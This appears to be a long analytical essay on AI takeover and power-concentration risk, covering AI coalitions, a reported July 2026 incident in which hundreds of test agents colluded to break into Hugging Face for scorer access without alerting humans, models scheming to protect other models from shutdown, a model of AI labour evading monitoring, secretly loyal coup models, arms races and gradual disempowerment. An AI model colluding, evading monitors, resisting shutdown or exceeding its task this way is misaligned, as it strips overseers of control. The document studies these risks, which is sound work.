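Nearly all the models so far have two players, AI and humanity, and count the strength of every AI system on the AI side. In the last of the five contests, for example, AI was 3.2 times as strong as people, who won 3% of the time at m = 3. People would have won 20% of the time if half of that AI strength had stayed out of the fight, and 81% if that half had fought for them. If every system that doesn't join the attack helps people resist it, the attackers in that contest need about two thirds of all AI strength to have even odds.

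It isn't obvious how to count AI systems. *How to Count AIs*, a law article about liability, points out that they have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. It also notes that a "single" agent today often consists of several instances running on different models. A thousand copies of one model could count as one side or a thousand, depending on how they behave.

### Why they might act together

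AI systems are cheap to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Copies share whatever dispositions training gave them, so if one would turn against people in some situation, the others probably would too. They may also find each other easier to predict than human conspirators do, because each copy can consider what it would do in the others' place.

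Communication would also help AI systems act as one side. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on research about cartels, which finds that collusion is easier when a few actors deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. A few widely used models that work together all day and read each other's output could meet all these conditions.

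AI systems with different goals might also share a grievance, such as their owners' right to delete or retrain them. One critic of Barnett imagined AI systems acquiring more than 95% of all capital within a few years while having no say in politics. In that scenario, governments would be tempted to tax the wealth away, and the AI systems would have a common reason to resist.

Two AI systems could unite most completely by negotiating a merger, in which they agree to replace themselves with a successor that pursues a mixture of both their goals. If each could check how the successor worked, neither would have to trust the other to keep the agreement afterwards.

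A group of AI systems might even act as a unit without any member having planned it. Hammond and colleagues warn that a group can develop goals and abilities that nobody could attribute to an individual system. But they list collusion as only one of three ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong. The other two would weaken an AI bloc: conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate, and miscoordination, where systems with the same goal get in each other's way.

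### Barnett's case against a single bloc

Barnett doubts that war would be worthwhile for an AI, and he also doubts that AI systems would form a unified side to wage it. He argues that wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses are all very unequal, but one holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. If AI systems follow the same pattern, no single system could easily overrule all the others.

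One critic suggested adding the power of different species to his list, since one species does dominate the others. Another argued that the best AI model is a natural monopoly, because training costs so much and few customers would want the second best. Several developers have competed so far, but the argument would be stronger if costs kept rising.

Barnett's second argument is that coordination is a matter of degree. Today's AI systems can't merge their goals, and he expects their ability to coordinate to improve step by step. Power would then concentrate gradually, so people could see the harm coming and respond. He thinks people will hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than humans, and that if near-perfect coordination comes later, our smarter descendants can deal with it.

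Critics replied that people often notice a problem long before they do much about it, as with climate change, and that there may be no solution left once AI is in control. One critic also objected that developers already merge models by combining their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Barnett answered that he meant merging two agents' values into one agent, which is different. His answer seems right, but it leaves open how hard such a merger would be for more capable systems.

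Barnett argues that copies of an AI model would not automatically be allies. Developers adapt each model for different uses, which makes the copies less alike. Even exact copies might each want resources for themselves, just as identical twins with the same taste in houses may bid against each other. Some people expect copies to cooperate because each knows that the others reason as it does. Barnett replies that the hard part of coordination is synchronising work without waste, which is why large organisations become inefficient.

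The most damaging reply is that AI systems could take control of people's resources and institutions even while competing with each other, just as Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. Barnett responds that Spain and the peoples it conquered had separate legal systems and little shared history, while AI systems will develop within our institutions. Rivalry between AI systems therefore protects people only if some of them have a reason to defend those institutions.

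### How alike the models are

Experiments with current models partly support Barnett. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games from economics. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the most cooperative model, Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated 71.5% of the time, and the least cooperative, GPT-5 Nano, 1.5%. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability. The cooperation rates of Anthropic's four most capable models were within 2.5 percentage points of each other.

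This suggests that a bloc is more likely among one developer's models than across the industry. Even a bloc like that might not last, because dispositions change between generations and later models might not keep up an alliance. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's.

The last round of a repeated game shows whether players cooperate when nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth and last, when Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. AI allies that behaved like Gemini would turn on each other after beating their common enemy, too late to help people.

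Affonso tested 25 models in short text games, and all of them did well in games where both players gain by making matching choices. The models may therefore have little trouble working together when their interests coincide. But they played for points, against an opponent described only as another player, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would side with each other against people. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports experiments in which models acted to save other AI models from shutdown, although their instructions didn't mention doing so.

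### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

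The usual obstacle to collective action is free riding, or sharing the benefits while leaving the work to others. These agents did little of it. They shared what they learned, took on assignments from each other, and in some cases risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also developed rules for vetoing each other's plans, though these sometimes broke down and some agents complained that others had ignored them.

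Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part, and they found none that tried to alert a human. This is evidence against the view that some AI systems would come to people's aid, because these agents had plenty of opportunity to do so.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems share lasting goals. About 95% of the agents were instances of one OpenAI model, and the rest were instances of another. They had similar tasks, many of them impossible, and expected the same automatic scorer to judge their work. AI analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications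 in detail.

Several of the agents that appeared to sacrifice themselves also had little to lose by helping others, because they thought they had already spoiled their own chances of passing. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain part of their behaviour. The same agents might have competed if only a few of them could have passed.

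Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) takes a more alarmed view. Six months earlier, the known cases of cheating typically involved single agents exploiting flaws in a test. She writes that, compared with those cases, this incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She worries that after another jump of this size, agents might try to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company and draw later models into it. They would then share a goal that outlasts the task, which the July agents seem to have lacked. The speed of the change also weakens Barnett's second argument, because people may not have time to respond if coordination improves this much in six months.

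### A model without two sides

In a model published in 2026 by the AI research group EleutherAI, main author David Johnston divides the work of building the next generation of AI into three pools, instead of treating humans and AI as two unified sides. Cooperative AI labour helps people oversee and correct future systems. Uncooperative AI labour makes future systems harder to oversee and passes on the same tendency. Human labour stays constant, so its share shrinks as AI labour grows.

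AI work is divided by behaviour, so one system can contribute to both AI pools. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its work counts toward the uncooperative pool.

Let q_u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, q_c the cooperative share, and q_h the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. (The letters below are simpler than Johnston's, and they give people and cooperative AI the same rate of accidents, as his main estimate does.) New uncooperative labour is

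U = (1 − f) × (ℓ(q_c + q_h) + p × q_u)

The first term in the second bracket is leakage, the uncooperative labour that people and cooperative AI produce by accident. The leakage rate ℓ is about 6%. The second term is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more of itself. At p = 1, it does so as effectively as cooperative labour does. People and cooperative AI catch and fix a fraction f of the uncooperative labour from both terms.

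If T is all new labour, the uncooperative share changes according to

q_u′ = γ(U/T − q_u)

The share rises whenever new labour is less cooperative than existing labour. The constant γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones but doesn't affect where the share ends up. The model measures change against the growth of AI labour instead of time, so faster AI progress leads to the same outcomes sooner.

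Observation can improve or worsen. People and cooperative AI add to a stock of monitoring methods, while a stock of evasion grows for two reasons. Uncooperative AI works on avoiding detection, and AI also becomes harder to oversee as it takes on larger and less familiar work. With Johnston's main estimates, the additions for each unit of growth are roughly in these proportions:

monitoring: q_c + q_h

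evasion: T + 2q_u

The 2 means that uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion per unit as cooperative labour produces monitoring. Monitors cover a fraction of misbehaviour equal to the monitoring stock divided by the sum of the monitoring and evasion stocks. Developers have fixed about 56% of what the monitors cover, so f is about 0.28 when coverage is 50%.

### Why the uncooperative share rises

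Johnston's main estimates start with an uncooperative share of 5% and five units of human labour for each unit of AI labour. Under the equations, about 5% of new labour is then uncooperative, so the share holds steady. If human labour becomes negligible and nothing else changes, 8% of new labour is uncooperative. The proportion rises because human work, though it sometimes produces uncooperative AI by accident, mostly dilutes the influence that existing uncooperative systems have on the next generation.

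A larger pool of uncooperative AI labour then produces more evasion. By the time the uncooperative share reaches 25%, monitors cover only about a third of misbehaviour. New labour is also about 25% uncooperative at that point, so the share stops rising. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk. On the main path, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, if AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

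The long-run result depends heavily on self-propagation. Solving the equations with the other estimates unchanged gives the following shares.

| Self-propagation, p | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.03 | 35% |
| 1.04 | 100% |

Johnston likewise reports that a rise of about 3 to 4% in self-propagation tips the system into full takeover. Beyond that point, uncooperative labour undermines monitoring faster than people and cooperative AI can rebuild it, and no stable mixture of cooperative and uncooperative labour remains.

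The uncooperative share changes extremely slowly near the tipping point, which makes the tipping point less alarming than it looks. At p = 1.04, AI labour would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^30 for the uncooperative share to rise from 40% to 50%. As AI labour grew to a thousand times human labour, the paths for p = 1.00 and p = 1.04 would probably differ by only a few percentage points. A fast takeover in this model requires a much larger advantage in self-propagation or much more leakage.

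AI systems might or might not act as one side. When Johnston drew the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges, 35% of the simulated paths ended with an uncooperative share below 10%. Among the paths that ended above 20%, a tenth had crossed 20% by about the time AI labour matched human labour.

### Where the numbers come from

Johnston roughly estimates the starting uncooperative share at 5%. Studies by OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that monitors observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of tasks, and he guesses that they catch half of it, though catch rates in tests of monitoring range from 30% to 90%. He uses five Anthropic reports, in which misbehaviour scores halved about every four months, to estimate how fast developers fix known problems. He then chooses the leakage rate that would keep today's uncooperative share steady.

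There is almost no evidence for the value of p. Johnston sets it to 1 partly because each pool could copy the other's best methods. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* identifies the moment when misbehaviour no longer needs human help as the most important thing to understand. Almost no misbehaviour propagates itself today, but the model assumes that all of it does, in anticipation of a change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%.

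Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Some kinds of uncooperative behaviour will spread better than others and dominate their pool, which would raise p over time. Letting leakage and self-propagation fluctuate lowers the fraction of safe paths from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

The model also leaves out policy changes. People might respond to rising misbehaviour by moving money from AI development to safety, and EleutherAI estimates that tripling monitoring would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. The model omits attacks by a large uncooperative pool on the cooperative one too, so its equations are least reliable when the uncooperative share is high, including at the 25% in the main result. Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions and regards the model as a first step toward an early warning system.

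Observed misbehaviour would be an imperfect warning. If, when AI labour matches human labour, it is no higher than today, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But every safe path in the simulations has an unsafe counterpart with almost the same observed misbehaviour.

### Which predictions change

Johnston's equations do not require uncooperative systems to share a goal or even know about each other. The systems need only evade oversight and pass on the tendency to do so. People could therefore lose control of AI development without facing a unified opponent, and w, the chance of winning an open contest, would measure only a small part of the danger.

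Rivalry among AI systems should make any open contests happen sooner. A single AI with improving prospects does best to wait, but an AI with rivals may lose its chance if one of them moves first. Like the risk of shutdown in the timing rule given earlier, this risk favors acting sooner. Earlier attempts would come from weaker systems and fail more often, so people would get more warnings than they would from a single AI that waited.

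Bargaining becomes harder in one respect, because no AI system can make promises for the others or for the next generation. But people could ask some AI systems to enforce agreements with the rest. Those systems might provide the outside authority that the two-sided commitment problem lacks. A preventive attack on all AI would also make less sense, because it would destroy people's own allies.

These advantages depend on AI allies that are reliable and different enough from the systems they oppose. In Mohseni's selection model, monitoring can collapse when the monitors come from the population they watch, and the July agents show how readily instances of one model can join the same scheme. For a forecast of w, the number of AI systems therefore matters less than how many of them would fail in the same way at the same time.

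## How AI could concentrate power in a few people

AI systems might also act as one side because they all obey the same few people. The capability gap that matters is then between the people who control advanced AI and everyone else. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe an extreme case in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company whose monopoly a court could still break up would not meet this definition.

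### Routes to concentrated power

One way AI could concentrate power is through the economy. If AI replaces most human labour, income will shift from workers to whoever owns the AI, and a company running services that a country can't do without could dictate terms to its government. A few companies already dominate some of the inputs AI needs. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA had 83% of the AI chip market in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies still compete and are subject to the courts, but anyone who wanted to control most of the world's AI would need to take over only a few companies.

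A military route is more direct. A government with far better AI might disable its rivals' defences, or use automated surveillance and policing on its own citizens. A leader could also seize power from within, in a coup or by gradually weakening courts and elections.

The last route is control of information. Someone who controlled the AI systems that people consult for news and advice could censor facts or spread propaganda. In the eight-week experiment described earlier, a chatbot's covert arguments moved opinion by only about one percentage point. Censorship might have a larger effect, since people can't easily object to omissions they don't notice.

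### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn against them. Company heads have needed boards and executives. Ordinary people have had some influence too, because rulers needed their labour, taxes and military service. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken all these checks by doing the work itself.

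*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies might use AI to seize power. They could create an AI workforce loyal to one person, and it might eventually include armies of robots and drones. A head of state might be able to order such loyalty openly, but a company executive would probably have to hide it, for example by training a model that appears to serve the government but secretly serves the executive. Such secret loyalties could be hard to detect.

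People can protect against a coup because those whose help it needs might refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is only 12%. If AI systems that always obeyed the coup's leaders replaced 15 of the commanders, the chance would rise to 59%.

AI could also make a coup harder. If developers trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, all 15 copies would probably refuse, and the coup would fail even if every human commander obeyed. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on who decides what the model is loyal to, and on whether anyone else can check.

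The measure of AI's independence from human labour, θ, can also describe a ruler's independence from other people. When the ruler's θ is low, soldiers and workers can withhold something valuable. As θ approaches 1, their welfare comes to depend on how much the ruler cares about them.

### When an early lead becomes permanent

Countries could also gain power over one another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models competition between a leading bloc and a following bloc after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

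The model follows gaps between the blocs in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). Deployment means how widely a bloc uses its AI. The gaps are logarithms, so 0 is parity and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, they change each year according to

x′ = λ_x·x + b·min(z, h)

z′ = λ_z·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = λ_h·h + μ·y

Each λ shows how a gap changes by itself, and a negative λ closes it. The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. The leader learns from the AI it actually runs (b), better AI spreads faster (ρ), scarce hardware holds deployment back (τ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The income gap is

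y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

where k is the gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machinery. If investment responds fast, k matches x + z at once, so y equals x + z. If investment responds slowly, income takes longer to diverge. When hardware is the limit, h takes the place of z in the income formula.

If hardware is plentiful and λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, the lead grows when b × ρ is greater than λ_x × λ_z, which is 0.04. The lead shrinks if b and ρ are both 0.1, but if both are 0.3, the log gap doubles about every seven years. In that case, a leader who starts with twice the follower's income, and whose lead comes equally from better technology and wider use, would have about four times the follower's income after seven years and sixteen times after fourteen.

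If hardware is scarce, the lead grows when

b × μ > λ_x(λ_h + μ)

With λ_x and λ_h at −0.2, this requires b above 0.6 if μ is 0.05, but only above 0.2 if μ is 0.1. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader reinvests enough of its income in hardware.

If λ_x is positive, a technology gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion that benefits only the leader. The blocs then always diverge.

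Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the parameters at random from these ranges.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ_x | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of past research at the low end, automated AI research at the high end |
| λ_z | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λ_h | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| b and ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
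| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | From current cloud spending to a wartime effort of 10% of GDP |
| Output of AI relative to a human worker | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and greater efficiency |
| Yearly depreciation of capital | 7% to 12% | National accounts |
| Yearly boost to each gap during the head start | 0 to 1 | Chosen to include extreme cases |

The next table shows how often the gap closed, and how often the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

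| Head start | Gap closes | 100 times as rich, fast investment | 100 times as rich, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the blocs diverged slowly, and after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the range chosen for λ_x makes it positive in 62.5% of draws, so most runs diverge by design. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x. Of the roughly 1,500 runs expected to have a negative λ_x, a little over half converged and about 5% reached the hundredfold gap, nearly always because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. The results therefore depend mostly on whether one bloc can keep the benefits of automated AI research to itself.

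What a follower can do also depends on whether λ_x is positive or negative. Sytsma tested restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure, starting once the leader was five times as rich. At medium strength, they prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases where λ_x was negative, but in only 6% where it was positive. Starting the restrictions earlier generally helped more than making them stricter. When the leader is already five times as rich, a follower may be unable to impose them unless it or its allies control a chokepoint in the supply chain.

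Sytsma also acknowledges that if the follower's efforts to catch up became more effective as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. The model covers only income, not whether the leader could force other countries to do anything.

### Doubts about lasting leads

Past technologies have usually spread through imitation, and AI could also spread through theft. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. In Sytsma's model, leaks make λ_x more negative. In the scarce-hardware example with μ at 0.1, changing λ_x from −0.2 to −0.5 raises the learning rate (b) needed for divergence from 0.2 to 0.5. But theft helps rivals less when hardware is the limit, because a spy can copy a model but not a data centre.

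Fearon, whose theory of war underlies the bargaining models, doubts that even a lasting lead would let one state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and even a rival's hundredfold advantage in income might not change that.

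To defeat nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work without a realistic test. For example, a plan with 1,000 independent steps that each work 99.9% of the time would succeed only 37% of the time. Missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city, or a nuclear torpedo like the one Russia is developing.

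Turning better ideas into military power also takes time. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, agree on thousands of details and reorganise the armed forces. This delay would shrink as AI and robots take over that work.

Fearon concedes that he doesn't know what could be done if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He also questions how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely.

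Fearon's case against conquest seems strong for the near future, but it addresses only one route to concentrated power. Nuclear weapons deter foreign armies but don't protect citizens from their own government. Fearon worries more about AI spreading power too widely, by helping terrorists and other small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

### Racing to deploy first

States might race even if Fearon is right, since their decisions depend on what they believe they would win or lose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that could each deploy AGI. Let V be its value to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the loss each state suffers if it isn't. If the loser gets none of the value, the payoffs are:

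deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

following = −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I/π, but deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

For example, if I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 100, the region runs from V = 20 to V = 120. At V = 60, deploying first is worth −30 and following is worth −50, so a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so. If D were 1,000, the region would run from V = 20 to V = 1,020. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter states from racing, and widens the range in which they deploy against their own interest.

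This conclusion assumes the rival is certain to deploy. If neither state deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −30. Suppose a state thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability q. Waiting is then worth −50q, so at V = 60 the state should deploy only if q is above 60%. With D at 1,000, q would have to be above 96%. A worse catastrophe therefore gives each state more reason to wait, as long as it thinks the other might wait too.

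In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint can be stable. Tan responds that their model covers the decision to start a race, while his covers a race already under way. He places the United States and China in the suicide region today, and Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same claim. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that there is a race. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They warn that talk of a race could start one, which would raise q in the example.

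States may also hurry because each trusts its own AI more than its rival's. In Tan's model, a state that gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40% would deploy at any positive V, rather than only when V is above 20. This effect grows with D, so the people most worried about a catastrophe may have the most reason to rush.

Sharing the benefits would slow the race. If the loser received a share S of the value, deploying first would be better only when V was above I/((1 − 2S)π). A share of about 45% would raise that threshold from 20 to about 220, the point at which the two states together expect to gain. But the commitment problem would arise again, because a winner that dominated its rival could refuse to pay. If Fearon is right, the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent and much of its independence, so it would have less reason to rush in the first place.

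### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would bring three dangers. The first is that the country that started the race could be overtaken, since at most one can win.

The second is war. A race could encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would start a preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power's data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Still, the United States risked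 nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an obvious intelligence explosion, or a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could create similar risks.

The third danger is losing control of AI. Building AGI is faster without regard for safety, so a race rewards developers who take fewer precautions. A race also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder.

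The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but argues the opposite, that the United States should build a large lead so that it can slow down and work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that the American government has shown little interest in using a lead this way. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

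They recommend that the two countries cooperate on safety research, so that whoever deploys superintelligence first is more likely to know how to align it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever path AI takes. This would include countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, but wouldn't require winning the race or restricting it.

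### When the winner doesn't control its AI

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI has few people left to restrain the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it.

The reader acknowledged that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would be evidence that it was aligned with them. But the evidence would be weak if the AI still needed them, because under the timing rule described earlier, an AI with improving prospects might leave a ruler in office until it could manage alone.

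Some protections against AI takeover make it easier for people to seize power. An AI that follows its operators' orders exactly is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it is also a better tool for a coup. Training it to refuse unlawful orders would help against a coup, but if it misunderstood the law, it might also refuse a legitimate correction.

There is a similar choice about how many developers should build advanced AI. Putting all the work in one secure project would end the race and leave fewer groups that could make a fatal mistake, but whoever ran the project would have no rival. Releasing powerful models to everyone would prevent such a monopoly, but more systems could go wrong and the terrorists Fearon describes would get more help.

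Enforcing AI safety standards can also concentrate power. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage suggests limiting access to advanced chips to those who meet agreed safety standards, with remote off-switches for those who violate them. If one government held the switches, it could use them against competitors that had done nothing unsafe. Sharing control of the switches would reduce that danger, but might slow the response to an AI that was escaping human control.

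Independent audits could help with both dangers, because a model that secretly serves either one person or its own goals has to hide this from testers. But audits would do little about a head of state who openly ordered AI systems to obey nobody else.

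## How people could lose influence without a contest

People could also lose influence without anyone, human or AI, trying to take it from them. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued this in 2025, calling the process gradual disempowerment. Kulveit's *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) gives a short version of the argument, which is that civilisation serves human ends mostly because people are useful to economies, states and cultures, so it will probably serve those ends less once human thinking stops being useful.

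### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fact that large institutions have needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Ideas have spread only through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out. Votes and consumer choice also give people some direct control, but people can keep that control more easily when institutions need them.

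Governments that rely on oil revenue give this premise some support, since many tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they don't need, partly because pensioners vote. Institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them, though in both cases many people still work.

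Next, competition replaces people with AI. A firm that keeps human managers when AI is cheaper and better will lose customers, and an army that does so may fall behind its rivals. Suppose organisations run by people make up nine-tenths of an economy, and those run by AI make up the rest but grow 5% a year faster. The two groups would be equal in size after about 45 years, or after about 12 if the difference were 20%. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because an owner who resists ends up with a smaller share of the economy.

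The systems also affect one another. As firms earn more from AI, they have more money for lobbying, while workers have less. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to favour them. If AI produces most of the news and entertainment, people may come to think that handing decisions to AI is sensible. People often use politics to resist economic change, but this change would also reduce their political influence.

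People could lose influence without any AI planning it, even if each system does just what its owner asks. Removing competition might not prevent this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI whose goal is to promote human welfare could find it rational to leave people with authority in name only.

Helping one person can weaken another, as a simulation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows. An AI assistant served one person while a bystander shared the same environment. When a highly capable assistant worked out the person's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost influence in 96% of the generated settings. When the assistant instead tried to increase its user's power to act, the bystander lost influence in 27%. The environments were simple and artificial, so the results show that the effect is possible but not how common it would be in a real economy.

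### Wages and the labour share

If AI were already replacing human participation, workers' share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee compensation (wages and benefits) was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income.

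AI probably explains little of the long decline. On a different measure, used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). That fall began about two decades before chatbots came into wide use. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr sees "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, although there are signs that it is replacing some younger, less experienced ones (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

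Workers' pay can rise even as their share of total income falls. If total income grows by 5% and pay by 3%, workers' share drops from 50% to about 49%, but they are better off. The share is a poor measure of influence because it leaves out votes, property and the ability to strike.

Economic models suggest that if computing can do everything a worker does, employers have no reason to pay the worker more than that computing costs. If doing an accountant's work took $80,000 of computing a year, the accountant could still earn up to $80,000. If the computing cost fell to $8,000, the most an employer would pay the accountant would also fall to $8,000.

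Labour's share of income can approach zero even if wages never fall. Suppose 10 units of computing could do the work of the whole workforce, and the economy already has 10 units doing similar work. Workers then earn half of the combined income. If the stock of computing grows to 990 units and each unit still earns the same, workers are paid as much as before, but their share is 1%. They could live well, but a strike by all of them would stop only 1% of production.

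These models assume that AI can do every kind of work and that people don't prefer a human for any of it. As in Smith's argument about comparative advantage, wages also depend on whether computing stays scarce.

### What people hand over to chatbots

There is more direct evidence about influence over personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

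The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. They also looked for signs that it had, such as a user regretting a message the AI wrote.

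| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Signs of distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of distorted value judgments | None found |

The rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million daily conversations would be 76,000 a day. The rates also vary by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

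The study covers one company's product for one week, and the researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. They probably missed people who regretted a decision later or never noticed that a belief was false. But some conversations with potential for harm may not have caused any. The classifiers also made mistakes, though more than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's rating on the severity scale.

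In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This might reflect a change in the models, in who gave ratings, or in how willing people were to discuss their problems.

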